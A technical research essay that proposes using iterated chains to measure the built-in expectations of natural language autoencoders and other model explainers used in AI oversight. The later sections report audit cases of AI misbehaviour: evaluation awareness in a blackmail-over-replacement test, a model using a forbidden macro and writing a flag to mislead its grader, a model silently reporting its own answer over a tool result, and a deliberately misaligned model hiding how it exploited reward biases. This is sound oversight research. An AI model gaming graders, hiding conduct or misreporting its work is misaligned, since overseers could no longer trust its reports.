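Testing a label by how well it predicts a neuron's responses can't show whether the label captures what the neuron does or something that usually goes along with it. Šekrst and Geld describe this limit, which OpenAI's researchers had acknowledged for their neuron labels. "Surprise" and "exclamation marks", for instance, might predict nearly the same passages. An example chain would show clearly which of the two the explainer prefers, since evidence that fits both equally well leaves their prior odds unchanged. But the chain can't show which label is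 right about the neuron.

Free-text explanations are also hard to count. Researchers could have a judge model group similar explanations, or they could give the explainer a fixed list, as in the experiment with amoebae. The list makes counting easy but leaves out explanations the researchers didn't think of.

### Through one number

In a rate chain, the explainer estimates one rate, such as how often a target model suspects it is being tested. The chain works like the coin chains on GPT-4, with simulated cases in place of coin flips. The rate is the hypothesis and the cases are the data, so the chain should settle on the explainer's prior over rates. Researchers know the exact rule the computer uses to generate the cases and can state it in the prompt.

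Showing the explainer few cases per link works better than showing it many, because the starting rate's influence fades in fewer links. Suppose the explainer's prior is worth ten imagined cases, as in the earlier formula for learners with imagined sentences. If each link shows it ten simulated cases, the starting rate's influence halves at each link and falls below 1% after seven. With 100 cases per link, 91% of the influence remains after each link, and it takes 49 links to fall below 1%. Researchers should also vary the starting count, to rule out the copying rule that produced the false prior for coins.

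The form of the cases determines what the chain measures. If they are given as text, such as "the model suspected a test in 3 of 10 transcripts", the chain measures what the explainer expects when it reads a report, without using any activations. An activation oracle can answer questions about several activations in its prompt, so researchers could give it ten real ones. Three might come from transcripts in which the target openly says it suspects a test, and seven from transcripts with no sign of suspicion. The chain would then also reflect how the oracle reads activations, including its errors. If the oracle missed half of the cases of suspicion and didn't allow for this, the chain would settle on too low a rate of suspicion.

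An NLA's verbalizer can't answer such a question, because its prompt is fixed. A second model could read ten of its descriptions and estimate the rate, but the result would depend on both models.

### Which design to use

A rate chain is the best choice when overseers already know which claim worries them, because it returns probabilities that they can compare with other evidence. A passage chain suits an NLA when overseers don't yet know which claims to look for. Before building either, researchers can run the verbalizer on a sample of its training text. This gives them the end point of an ideal closed loop with much less work.

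| Design | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | Whether verbalizer and reconstructor fit together; where repeated reconstruction leads | A prior separate from the training corpus; wrong wording that the reconstructor undoes | Does this NLA stay stable on its own output? |
| Passage chain | Themes that return from many starts; descriptions that contradict their passage | The verbalizer's prior apart from the writer's | What does this NLA tend to write about real activations, whatever the starting text? |
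| Example chain | Which of several explanations the explainer favours when the examples fit them all | Which explanation is true of the target; anything about how a verbalizer reads vectors | Which labels does this explainer reach for too easily? |
| Rate chain | The probabilities an explainer gives to different rates | Claims that nobody thought to ask about; the prior behind an NLA's free text | How often does this explainer expect a target to suspect a test? |

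## Running the chain and reading the result

This procedure is for a passage chain, in which a writer model turns each description into the target's next passage. Most of it would also suit the other three designs. Like the designs, the procedure is a proposal, and it draws on chains run with people and chat models and on tests of NLAs.

### Deciding what to count

A run produces thousands of descriptions. Researchers should decide how to code them before reading any, because it is easy to find a pattern in that much text. The simplest method is a yes-or-no code, such as whether a description identifies the text as part of a test or evaluation. The chain's end point is then a percentage. If researchers don't yet know what to look for, they can sort the descriptions into a fixed list of themes. Coding individual claims gives more detail, but the names and numbers in an NLA's descriptions vary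 so much that most claims would appear only once.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote a prompt to ask a language model nearly the same yes-or-no question about each explanation. The hard part was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe the format of a task. They counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as a yes, because GPQA is a benchmark, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and found 97% agreement with the model.

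A grader that accurate works well for common claims but badly for rare ones. Suppose it misses 3% of the descriptions that make the claim and wrongly flags 3% of those that don't. A true share of 30% then comes out as 31%, but a true share of 2% comes out as 4.9%. Researchers can correct for this if they have graded enough descriptions by hand to know both error rates. With $o$ for the observed share, $t$ for the share of real cases that the grader catches and $f$ for the share of other descriptions that it wrongly flags, the true share is

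$$\frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

Existing prompts for checking an NLA's accuracy need changes before they can be used on a chain. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which reports the Carthage experiments, uses a prompt that has the grader skip any claim whose truth it can't determine. For a chain, the grader should count those claims, because an explainer's prior can influence a description most where the text doesn't settle whether a claim is true. The grader should also see the descriptions in random order, without the link number or the starting passage.

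### Starting points and settings

The starting passages should be as far apart as possible on the question being coded. For the question about tests, half could be exam questions and obvious test scenarios, and the other half recipes or letters. If every chain started from a recipe, a slow chain could stay near "no" for the whole run and look as if it had settled there. Running several chains from each passage helps separate the effect of the starting passage from chance.

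The verbalizer should sample at a temperature of 1, with no cut-off on unlikely tokens. Ready-made settings often differ. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. *NLA Activation Verbalizer*, anicka's download page for a Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, gives a sample command that sets the temperature to 0.5. Either setting could shift the end point away from the prior.

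Verbalizers are also sensitive to the constant that multiplies the activation before it goes into the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a value near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. For a released verbalizer, researchers should keep the constant fixed at the value used in training.

The writer's prompt should ask for a passage that fits the description, without mentioning tests, because an incidental word in the prompt could have the same effect as the sentence about the screen that Ren and colleagues planted. Keeping the writer's temperature the same throughout matters more than its exact value, since the chain isn't meant to measure the writer.

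A pilot run helps decide how long the chains should be. For a yes-or-no code, the correlation between neighbouring links estimates the shrink factor $\lambda$, the share of the starting value's influence that each link preserves. If $\lambda$ is 0.425, as in the earlier example, no noticeable influence remains after 20 links. If it is 0.9, 12% remains, and the chains need to be about twice as long.

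Researchers discard these early links and pool the rest. Neighbouring links resemble each other, so $N$ pooled links are worth only about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

independent ones. Forty chains of 60 links, with the first 20 discarded, leave 1,600 links. At a shrink factor of 0.425, these are worth about 645 independent draws, enough to measure a share of 30% with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Zhu and Griffiths's 100 chains of 12 links would give a standard error of about 4.6 points if only the last link counted. Long chains make better use of the links that come after the start has faded, but only a large number of chains can show whether some of them have got stuck.

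### Checking that the chains have merged

A single chain can look settled when it isn't. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model in a loop for 50 steps, starting from a sentence about music. One prompt asked the model to make the sentence more fluent without changing its meaning. At each step, Tacheny measured how similar the sentence was to the previous one and to the original, on a scale where 1 means the same. Similarity to the previous sentence stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75.

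Tacheny concludes that the loop had converged to an attractor. But the prompt included an instruction to preserve the meaning, so a loop that started from a sentence about football would presumably have levelled off somewhere else. The number of attractors also depended on how tightly sentences had to group together to count as one, with five at the strictest setting, two at a looser setting and one at the loosest. With a second prompt, which was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2 and no attractor appeared. Whether a loop settles can therefore depend on the instruction. These measurements are useful for following a run, but they can't replace a comparison of chains with different starts.

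Statisticians commonly make that comparison with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, written $\hat{R}$. It checks whether the chains differ from each other by more than the variation within each chain would explain. Take $n$ links from each chain after the early ones. Let $W$ be the average of the variances within the chains, and let $V$ be the variance of the chains' averages. Then

$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n} + \frac{V}{W}}$$

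Suppose four chains of 40 links have "yes" shares of 25%, 30%, 35% and 30%. Then $V$ is 0.0017, $W$ is 0.214, and $\hat{R}$ is 0.99. Another four chains have shares of 90%, 20%, 5% and 5%. Their average is also 30%, but it is meaningless because each chain has mostly stayed on its own answer, which raises $\hat{R}$ to 1.69.

Values close to 1 are good. Some statisticians insist on a limit of 1.01, but with 40 links per chain and a shrink factor of 0.425, even properly merged chains would typically score about 1.02, so 1.05 seems a reasonable limit here. The statistic would have flagged coin chains that split between all heads and all tails, which the Mann–Whitney test can miss. It can't detect a region that no chain has visited, so its reliability depends on the choice of starting passages.

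If the chains fail the test, the reason is often visible in the texts. In the paraphrasing loops of Wang and colleagues, the models predicted their next paraphrase with steadily more certainty, and the alternatives they sampled became more alike. Each text also became easier for the models to reconstruct from the one after it, as a two-step cycle requires. The table lists the main warning signs.

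| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step cycle | The verbalizer uses words in a swapped sense; a prompt demands a change at every step; the software passes on only the likeliest text | Compare descriptions with their passages; sample instead of picking the likeliest |
| Collapse to one text | Low temperature or a cut-off on unlikely tokens; a format with one easy answer; a prior that really is this narrow | Check the settings; change the format; draw many descriptions of one activation |
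| Dependence on the start | Too few links; descriptions so detailed that each one nearly fixes the next; a writer that copies wording | Run longer chains; shorten the descriptions; change the writer |
| Garbled text | Activations from the wrong layer or at the wrong scale; reconstructed vectors unlike any in training; a badly trained verbalizer | Run the verbalizer on ordinary text first |

### The first reading and the end point

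An overseer normally reads a description that the verbalizer produced in a single pass from a real text's activation. The end point of a chain reflects the verbalizer's prior applied over many passes, so it can greatly exaggerate the prior's effect on a single description.

In the earlier example of a passage chain that settles at 30%, the verbalizer reports suspicion of a test after 66% of passages with an artificial scenario and 5% of those without. If 10% of the starting passages contain such a scenario, the share of "suspects" descriptions is 11% at the first link, 22% at the second, 27% at the third and eventually 30%. An overseer who judged the error from the end point would expect a distortion of 20 points, but the first reading is off by only about one point.

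The error in the average is small because larger errors in individual readings mostly cancel out. The verbalizer misses a third of the artificial scenarios, but about 41% of the passages it flags contain no such scenario. The chain can't measure either kind of error, so researchers should run the verbalizer on real passages with known labels and record both.

The speed of the chain also matters. Each link moves the share a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the way to the end point, so two explainers can both settle at 30% but approach it at different rates. Starting from a share of 10%, an explainer with a shrink factor $\lambda$ of 0.425 moves 11.5 points in one link, while an explainer with a factor of 0.95 moves one point. The second explainer follows its input much more closely.

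Perez and colleagues compared scores such as toxicity at the first link with those at later links, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The later texts often differed significantly from the first ones. For a yes-or-no code, the gap is the difference between the shares of texts coded "yes". A report on an explainer should give both the first-link error, which describes ordinary use, and the end point, which describes repeated use or, if the conditions hold, the prior.

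### Four controls

Researchers can check the whole procedure by planting a prior of known strength in a verbalizer and seeing whether the chain recovers it. The Carthage sentence wouldn't work, because the verbalizer wrote it every time and reinforcement learning then removed it. They should plant the prior after the verbalizer's other training is finished, using a short round of supervised training.

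An experimenter can plant a fixed probability using two cities. For each training example, software picks Carthage with probability 0.7 and Rome with probability 0.3. Then, with probability 0.8, it finds a passage that names the chosen city; otherwise, it finds one that names the other city. The target description always names the chosen city. A verbalizer that learns this well should write "Carthage" after 90% of passages that name Carthage and 37% of those that name Rome.

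In the chain, software uses the same 80:20 rule to choose which city each new passage names. The chain should settle at 70% Carthage, or at 30% when run with a second copy trained with the probabilities reversed. If both results are near 50%, some part of the procedure is erasing the prior. Success would show that the method can recover an expectation about one word, though a vaguer expectation might be harder to recover.

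**Shuffled or random activations.** At every link, the verbalizer gets an activation from an unrelated real text instead of one from the new passage. The starting passage then can't affect any description, so the share should go straight to the verbalizer's average for such texts. If the ordinary chain does the same from its first link, the verbalizer isn't picking up the feature from the target. Random vectors are less informative because the verbalizer never trained on anything like them, but they can reveal stock phrases that it writes whatever the input.

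In one control, the writer sees the first passage at every link, along with the latest description, and has to write something that fits both. Chains from different starts should then stay apart. If they merge, either the writer is ignoring the passage or the code can't detect the difference between the starts, and merging in the main run means little.

**Prediction of single readings.** A recovered prior should predict how the verbalizer describes new passages. Zhu and Griffiths ran this kind of test with their gene task. The new passages should contain a different amount of evidence from those in the chain. In the earlier example, the same verbalizer's chain settled at 30% with one writer and 44% with another. For a passage with one artificial scenario, combining each end point with its writer's probabilities by Bayes' rule gives nearly the same prediction, 66% and 65%, so such passages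 can't show which end point is the better estimate.

If a passage contains two independent signs of a test, the predictions are 90% and 82%. A few hundred readings of similar passages could distinguish between them. If neither prediction fits, the verbalizer isn't combining evidence as the theory assumes, and the chain's end point shouldn't be called a prior.

### Finding out whose prior it is

A passage chain contains a verbalizer, a writer, a target and a grader, any of which could be responsible for the end point. Researchers can find out which by replacing one at a time and repeating the run. Replacing the grader takes the least work, because a new one can code the saved descriptions. All four combinations of the old and new verbalizer and writer are worth running. In this invented example, the second verbalizer reports suspicion after 80% of passages with an artificial scenario and 10%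 of those without.

| | First writer | Second writer |
|---|---|---|
| First verbalizer | 30% | 44% |
| Second verbalizer | 47% | 62% |

Changing the writer adds about 15 points and changing the verbalizer adds about 17, so neither alone accounts for the result. If only the rows had differed, the verbalizer would have been the main source.

It would be a mistake to assume that each component contributes equally. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Each model also debated a copy of itself, to show where it ends up without a different partner. Another model converted the final responses into vectors. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the final responses of models A and B against their own copies, and $m$ the final response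 of A against B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

The pull is 0 if A hasn't moved towards B's usual end point and 1 if it has moved the whole way. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and all five of its partners moved further towards it than it moved towards them. Haiku also commented on the conversation more than the other models did, and its partners began to do the same. When GPT-4o mini debated GPT-4.1 nano, nano moved 0.67 of the way and mini moved only 0.30. Ko and Geiping call nano especially malleable, though they report only this pairing for it.

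Some of the measured pull could be chance. Suppose B has no effect on A, and A's final responses vary from run to run. If the response used as $s_A$ is unusually far from B, the next one will probably be closer, which counts as pull. Models with more variable responses therefore look easier to influence by this measure. Researchers who use the measure on explainers could avoid the problem by taking the starting point from one set of solo runs and the direction from another.

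The final responses also moved sideways, by about 0.8 of the distance between the two models' usual end points. Part of this shift could also be chance, but a mixed pair may end up somewhere neither model goes alone. Grok's responses came to resemble its partners' in style while its stance stayed the same. Researchers should therefore judge each replacement by the code that answers their question, not by how similar the texts are overall.

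Testing a replacement warm start also requires a baseline for how much results vary between random seeds. Bazzani and Mossing trained each version of their NLA with three random seeds. Scores on their test of whether descriptions reveal that the target made something up varied so much between seeds that they didn't use the test to compare versions. If two verbalizers that differ only in their seed settle 15 points apart, a 15-point change after a new warm start doesn't show that the warm start mattered.

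Released models already allow some of these comparisons. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* provides a full series of verbalizer checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run, in which the FVE rose from 53% to about 78%. Running the same chain on an early and a late checkpoint, with the same target, would show whether that training changed the end point.

### A proposed plan for Qwen2.5-7B

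The smallest of Anthropic's released NLAs would be a practical first case because its verbalizer and target model fit together on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU), and a passage chain doesn't need the reconstructor. The list of released checkpoints, kitft, *NLA Models*, lists the verbalizer at 8 billion parameters. According to the model card, kitft, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the verbalizer reads activations from block 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the verbalizer and reconstructor together reached an FVE of 0.752 on a mixture of chats and web text. However, Lek and colleagues found more unsupported claims from this NLA than from the other three, so its result may not carry over to larger ones.

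The experiment would measure how often the verbalizer describes a text as part of a test or evaluation. Five chains would start from each of eight passages: an exam question, a benchmark question, a contrived ethical dilemma, a chat in which the user admits to testing the model, a recipe, a match report, a complaint about a product and a letter to a landlord. The writer would produce passages of about 200 tokens, and software would cut each one at a random point in its last third.

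| Run | Chains | Links per chain | Verbalizer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Main run | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Second writer | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Second verbalizer | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Second writer and second verbalizer | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Planted prior of 70% | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Planted prior of 30% | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Original passage shown again | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
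| Shuffled activations | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Single readings of labelled passages | none | none | 1,000 |
| Total | | | 15,600 |

The target processes one passage for every verbalizer call, and almost every call also needs the writer and the grader, for a total of about 59,000 model calls. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, twenty GPU-hours, including the training for the planted priors, would cost $60. If the writer and grader cost $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, they would add just under $30. Even if half the runs had to be repeated, the total would stay below $150. The larger expense is people's time to grade about 200 descriptions and label the 1,000 passages.

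The verbalizer on anicka's page could serve as the second one if it reads the same layer. If it doesn't, replacing the verbalizer also changes which activations the chain uses, so researchers would do better to train one with Anthropic's recipe and a new seed. With the standard error of 1.8 points calculated earlier, the plan could reliably detect differences between runs of more than about five points.

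Researchers without a GPU could repeat the main run on a larger model through Neuronpedia. Lin and Chanin describe a free service for the Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B NLAs, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour. Each link takes one request, so 2,400 links would take 20 hours. Planting the priors would still require a local copy, because it involves changing the verbalizer's weights.

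## Testing whether the prior changed an oversight finding

The proposed run on Qwen2.5-7B would measure how readily a verbalizer mentions tests. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions from an NLA's verbalizer suggested that the model often suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

### Suspicion that the model did not voice

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

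To count such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. If a grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions, they counted the transcript as showing test awareness. A second grader looked for suspicion in the model's own words. The team did this for seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations, and transcripts of ordinary use.

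The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's output never expressed suspicion. Among 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The team treats those two transcripts out of 50, or 4%, as an approximate noise floor. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores 6% may not differ from ordinary coding.

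Still, 4% is low when a single mention among 50 descriptions is enough to count a transcript. If each description independently had a 1% chance of mentioning a test for no reason, about 40% of transcripts would be counted. Under the same assumption of independence, a rate of 4% corresponds to about one description in 1,200. So this verbalizer doesn't mention tests indiscriminately, but it could have a prior that affects its descriptions only when a text looks like an exam.

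Auditors have since reported similar findings for later models. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The NLA's output described reasoning about a grader that this line was meant to mislead. Bazzani and Mossing cite cases from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. A verbalizer that began as a copy of a model trained against graders might well have a prior that favors mentioning them, so these cases also raise the question of whether the prior changed the finding.

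### Correcting a rate for the prior

In the earlier example of an explainer with a prior of 0.3, one cue, 4.5 times as likely if the target suspects a test, leads the explainer to report a 66% probability of suspicion. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 4.5 \approx 1.93, \qquad \frac{1.93}{1 + 1.93} \approx 66\%$$

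If targets really suspect a test in only 2% of cases, the same cue should lead to a much lower figure:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 4.5 \approx 0.092, \qquad \frac{0.092}{1 + 0.092} \approx 8.4\%$$

An overseer who knows the explainer's prior $\pi_e$ and the true base rate $\pi_t$ can correct a reported probability $r$ without knowing what the cue was. The corrected probability $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_e/(1-\pi_e)}$$

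With these numbers, the correction divides the odds by 21. An overseer could get $\pi_e$ from a chain that passes the checks described earlier. The base rate is harder to get, because nobody knows how often Opus 4.6 suspects a test, but the overseer can at least try several values. A base rate of 10% would give a corrected probability of 33%, and 50% would give 82%. In this example, an overseer can therefore learn very little from the reported 66% until someone has narrowed down the base rate.

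Comparisons are more reliable because the figure of 4.5 describes the evidence independently of the prior. The table compares a reading that contains the cue with one that doesn't.

| | Prior of 30% | Prior of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability with the cue | 66% | 8.4% |
| Reported probability without the cue | 5.1% | 0.25% |
| Gap in percentage points | 61 | 8 |
| Ratio of the odds | 36 | 36 |

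The ratio of the odds is the same in both columns, though the gap in percentage points isn't. The same reasoning applies to groups of transcripts. If a share $c$ of readings contains the cue, and the explainer reports suspicion with probability $q_1$ after the cue and $q_0$ without it, the overall share of reports is

$$q_0 + (q_1 - q_0)\,c$$

Only $c$ differs between groups. As long as $q_1$ is larger than $q_0$, the group with more cues gets more reports of suspicion. A constant prior can make the difference larger or smaller, but it can't reverse it or create one.

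This protection fails if the prior changes along with the condition. Suppose an explainer has a prior of 0.3 when a text looks like an exam and 0.05 when it looks like an ordinary request. Suppose also that the target never suspects anything, and that 20% of readings in both groups contain the cue by chance. The explainer will report suspicion for 17% of the exams and 4% of the requests. An overseer would see a clear difference between the groups that comes entirely from the explainer.

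A constant prior can also hide a real contrast if the explainer always states the more likely verdict. With a prior of 0.1, such an explainer never reports suspicion in either group, because one cue isn't enough to change its verdict. Counting a transcript as aware when any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test compresses differences near the top of the scale. If the share of descriptions that mention a test doubles from 2% to 4%, the share of transcripts counted as aware rises only from 64% to 87%.

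### Three attempts to move the measure

Nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 believes about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make it more or less suspicious and checked whether the measure rose or fell accordingly. As expected, the measure was higher in evaluations than in real use. On its own, this comparison is open to the objection about exams, because evaluations and coding sessions read differently. But the team also included real conversations that had been flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These resemble alignment tests on the surface, and the measure was low for them too. A prior triggered by sinister subject matter is therefore unlikely to explain the result, at least for the alignment evaluations.

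The second manipulation was steering. The researchers took the model's activations on a prompt with a statement that it was being tested, and subtracted its activations on a matched prompt without that statement. They then added the difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked through six evaluations. Adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six, including two question-and-answer benchmarks where the model's output showed no suspicion.

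The prompts stayed the same in these runs, so their format can't account for the change. The increase is weak evidence, since the NLA may only have been repeating what the researchers had added to the activations. The decrease is more informative, because removing something from the activations could lower the count only if the original count depended partly on them. It is still unclear whether the researchers removed a belief about being tested or just the topic of testing, which a model could represent while reading any exam question.

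For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise and some of the rates were already low.

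A drop in the target's suspicion could explain this result, but so could the verbalizer associating lettered options with benchmarks. Two further rewrites could separate these explanations. One would keep the exam format but add a credible reason for a real person to send it, such as a student pasting in homework. The other would remove the format but leave another reason for suspicion, such as a company that doesn't exist. If measured suspicion stayed high in the first case and fell in the second, the measure would reflect the verbalizer's prior more than the target's suspicion.

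The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model voiced suspicion. Fifty tokens from a response of several thousand will often miss the relevant passage, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is suitable for comparing conditions, and that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time. The algebra above supports this, provided the verbalizer's prior is about the same in the conditions compared.

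### Hypotheses that other methods confirmed

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One such prompt, which the model answered in Russian, mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. In five transcripts with five different languages, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well in advance and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

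The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. These examples exist independently of the verbalizer's prior, even if the prior influenced the guess.

In a second case, the model was supposed to use a code tool to compute a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on it. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem, and the model drew more on its own earlier answer than on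 the tool's result.

The descriptions also mentioned deception at the point where the model gave its answer. Because these mentions didn't appear earlier, the researchers took them to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graphs support the account of the arithmetic but don't settle whether the model was being deceptive. That question matters more to an overseer, and a verbalizer could easily guess deception from a report that looks wrong.

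For a more demanding test, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training documents described an invented Oxford paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide this. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the root cause of its behavior.

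Agents that could only talk to the model and use an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found this described in the NLA's output as one of the "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into separately labelled features, didn't reliably help.

The NLA's own training text didn't include the Oxford paper, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned. As in the example of Alice's country, the verbalizer might have decoded only "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and filled in the rest from what it had already learned. The audit would still reach the right answer, because the target had learned the same information. But the description wouldn't show that the target was representing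 the biases when it added the chocolate.

NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model often mentioned particular biases but didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activation did contribute. If the verbalizer were making the connection from memory alone, it should have done so at both layers.

A cleaner check uses a verbalizer that never learned the secret, as in the test with copies of a model that each conceal a different word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the verbalizer named the correct word at 12% or more of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The rate for other copies' words measures the combined effect of chance and the verbalizer's own expectations, and it is too low to explain the successes.

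### Telling a true account from a plausible one

An overseer often has to choose between several plausible accounts of what a model did. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï) tests this with line-ups of accounts. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote a short account that was true of the transcript, then produced rivals by changing one or two claims to something the transcript didn't contain. In an invented example, the user wants a cake recipe for six people in the true account and soup for four in a rival. A judge model then ranked the accounts using either an NLA's explanation or the transcript itself.

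Sometimes the wording alone gives away the true account. Denamganaï therefore measured how well the judge did with shuffled evidence, called this score the floor, and reported the share of the remaining distance that the right evidence covered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The NLA's explanations conveyed the subject of a conversation well but its details badly. The judge gained 92% to 100% from the transcript, but only 12% from the NLA's explanation for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It gained 19% from an activation oracle's answer to a general question, and at most 7% from a list of the words that the activation most directly favours. When the task was to identify which of several conversations an account described, methods that relied on the Qwen NLA gained 58% to 74%.

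A verbalizer that fills gaps from its prior would produce this pattern, but so would one that leaves the details out. A wrong detail taken from the prior doesn't favour any particular rival, so it lowers the gain just as a missing one does. The line-ups therefore measure lost information without showing how much of the loss is due to the prior. They could be adapted to show this by giving the rivals details that the verbalizer had favoured in a chain. A judge misled by the prior would then choose those rivals more often than it does with shuffled evidence.

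Denamganaï also tested a fact about the target's processing: whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. The correct verdict came from running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information. So at least some of what overseers want to know is present in the activation but missing from the explanation.

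*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached a similar result for causes in general. Its system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in real conversations and changes the prompt to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". After the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30.

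Each experiment of this kind became a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. The table shows how often a predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

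| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and Gemini did much worse with two of the tools. More queries and more token positions didn't change the result for Opus 4.8, and neither did a night of automated prompt improvement.

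One of the errors seems to have come from a prior. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied this name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, but xqc is also a well-known streamer, and the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. Given those descriptions, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would make no difference. With only the transcript, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer. The target may itself have associated "xqc" with famous streamers, in which case the descriptions were accurate but still suggested the wrong cause.

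Karvonen and colleagues found explicit causal statements in the NLA's descriptions for only three of 479 real causes (0.6%). When the NLA changed Opus's verdict, it moved the verdict towards "this edit will have no effect" more than four times in five. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that did have an effect and rose from 74% to 81% for those that didn't. Opus seems to have treated the absence of a stated cause as evidence against that cause, even though the descriptions almost never state causes explicitly. The readers in the earlier example made the same mistake when they didn't allow for a length limit.

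### Where descriptions did add something

In Bazzani and Mossing's tests on blogs, books and essays, Qwen3-8B did better with an NLA's descriptions than with the text, which seems to contradict CHIVE. A fixed prior can't explain a result like this, because a verbalizer that suggested the same answer for every text would do no better than chance. If each group has equal weight, it would be right a third of the time on the bloggers' three age groups and the books' three periods, and a ninth of the time on the essay writers' nine native languages.

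But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it just read the text, so these descriptions would have added little for a stronger model. The predictors in CHIVE were also much stronger than the models they were studying. Both results could hold if an NLA brings out information that a weak model has but can't report, and that a strong reader can infer from the transcript anyway. The value for oversight would then depend on whether the reader is stronger than the target, and people worry most about targets that are stronger than their readers.

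Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal that a model has made something up. They gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that lacked information needed to complete them, and kept the runs in which it reliably invented an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". When a transcript contained no invention, the judge wrongly found signs of one about 1% of the time.

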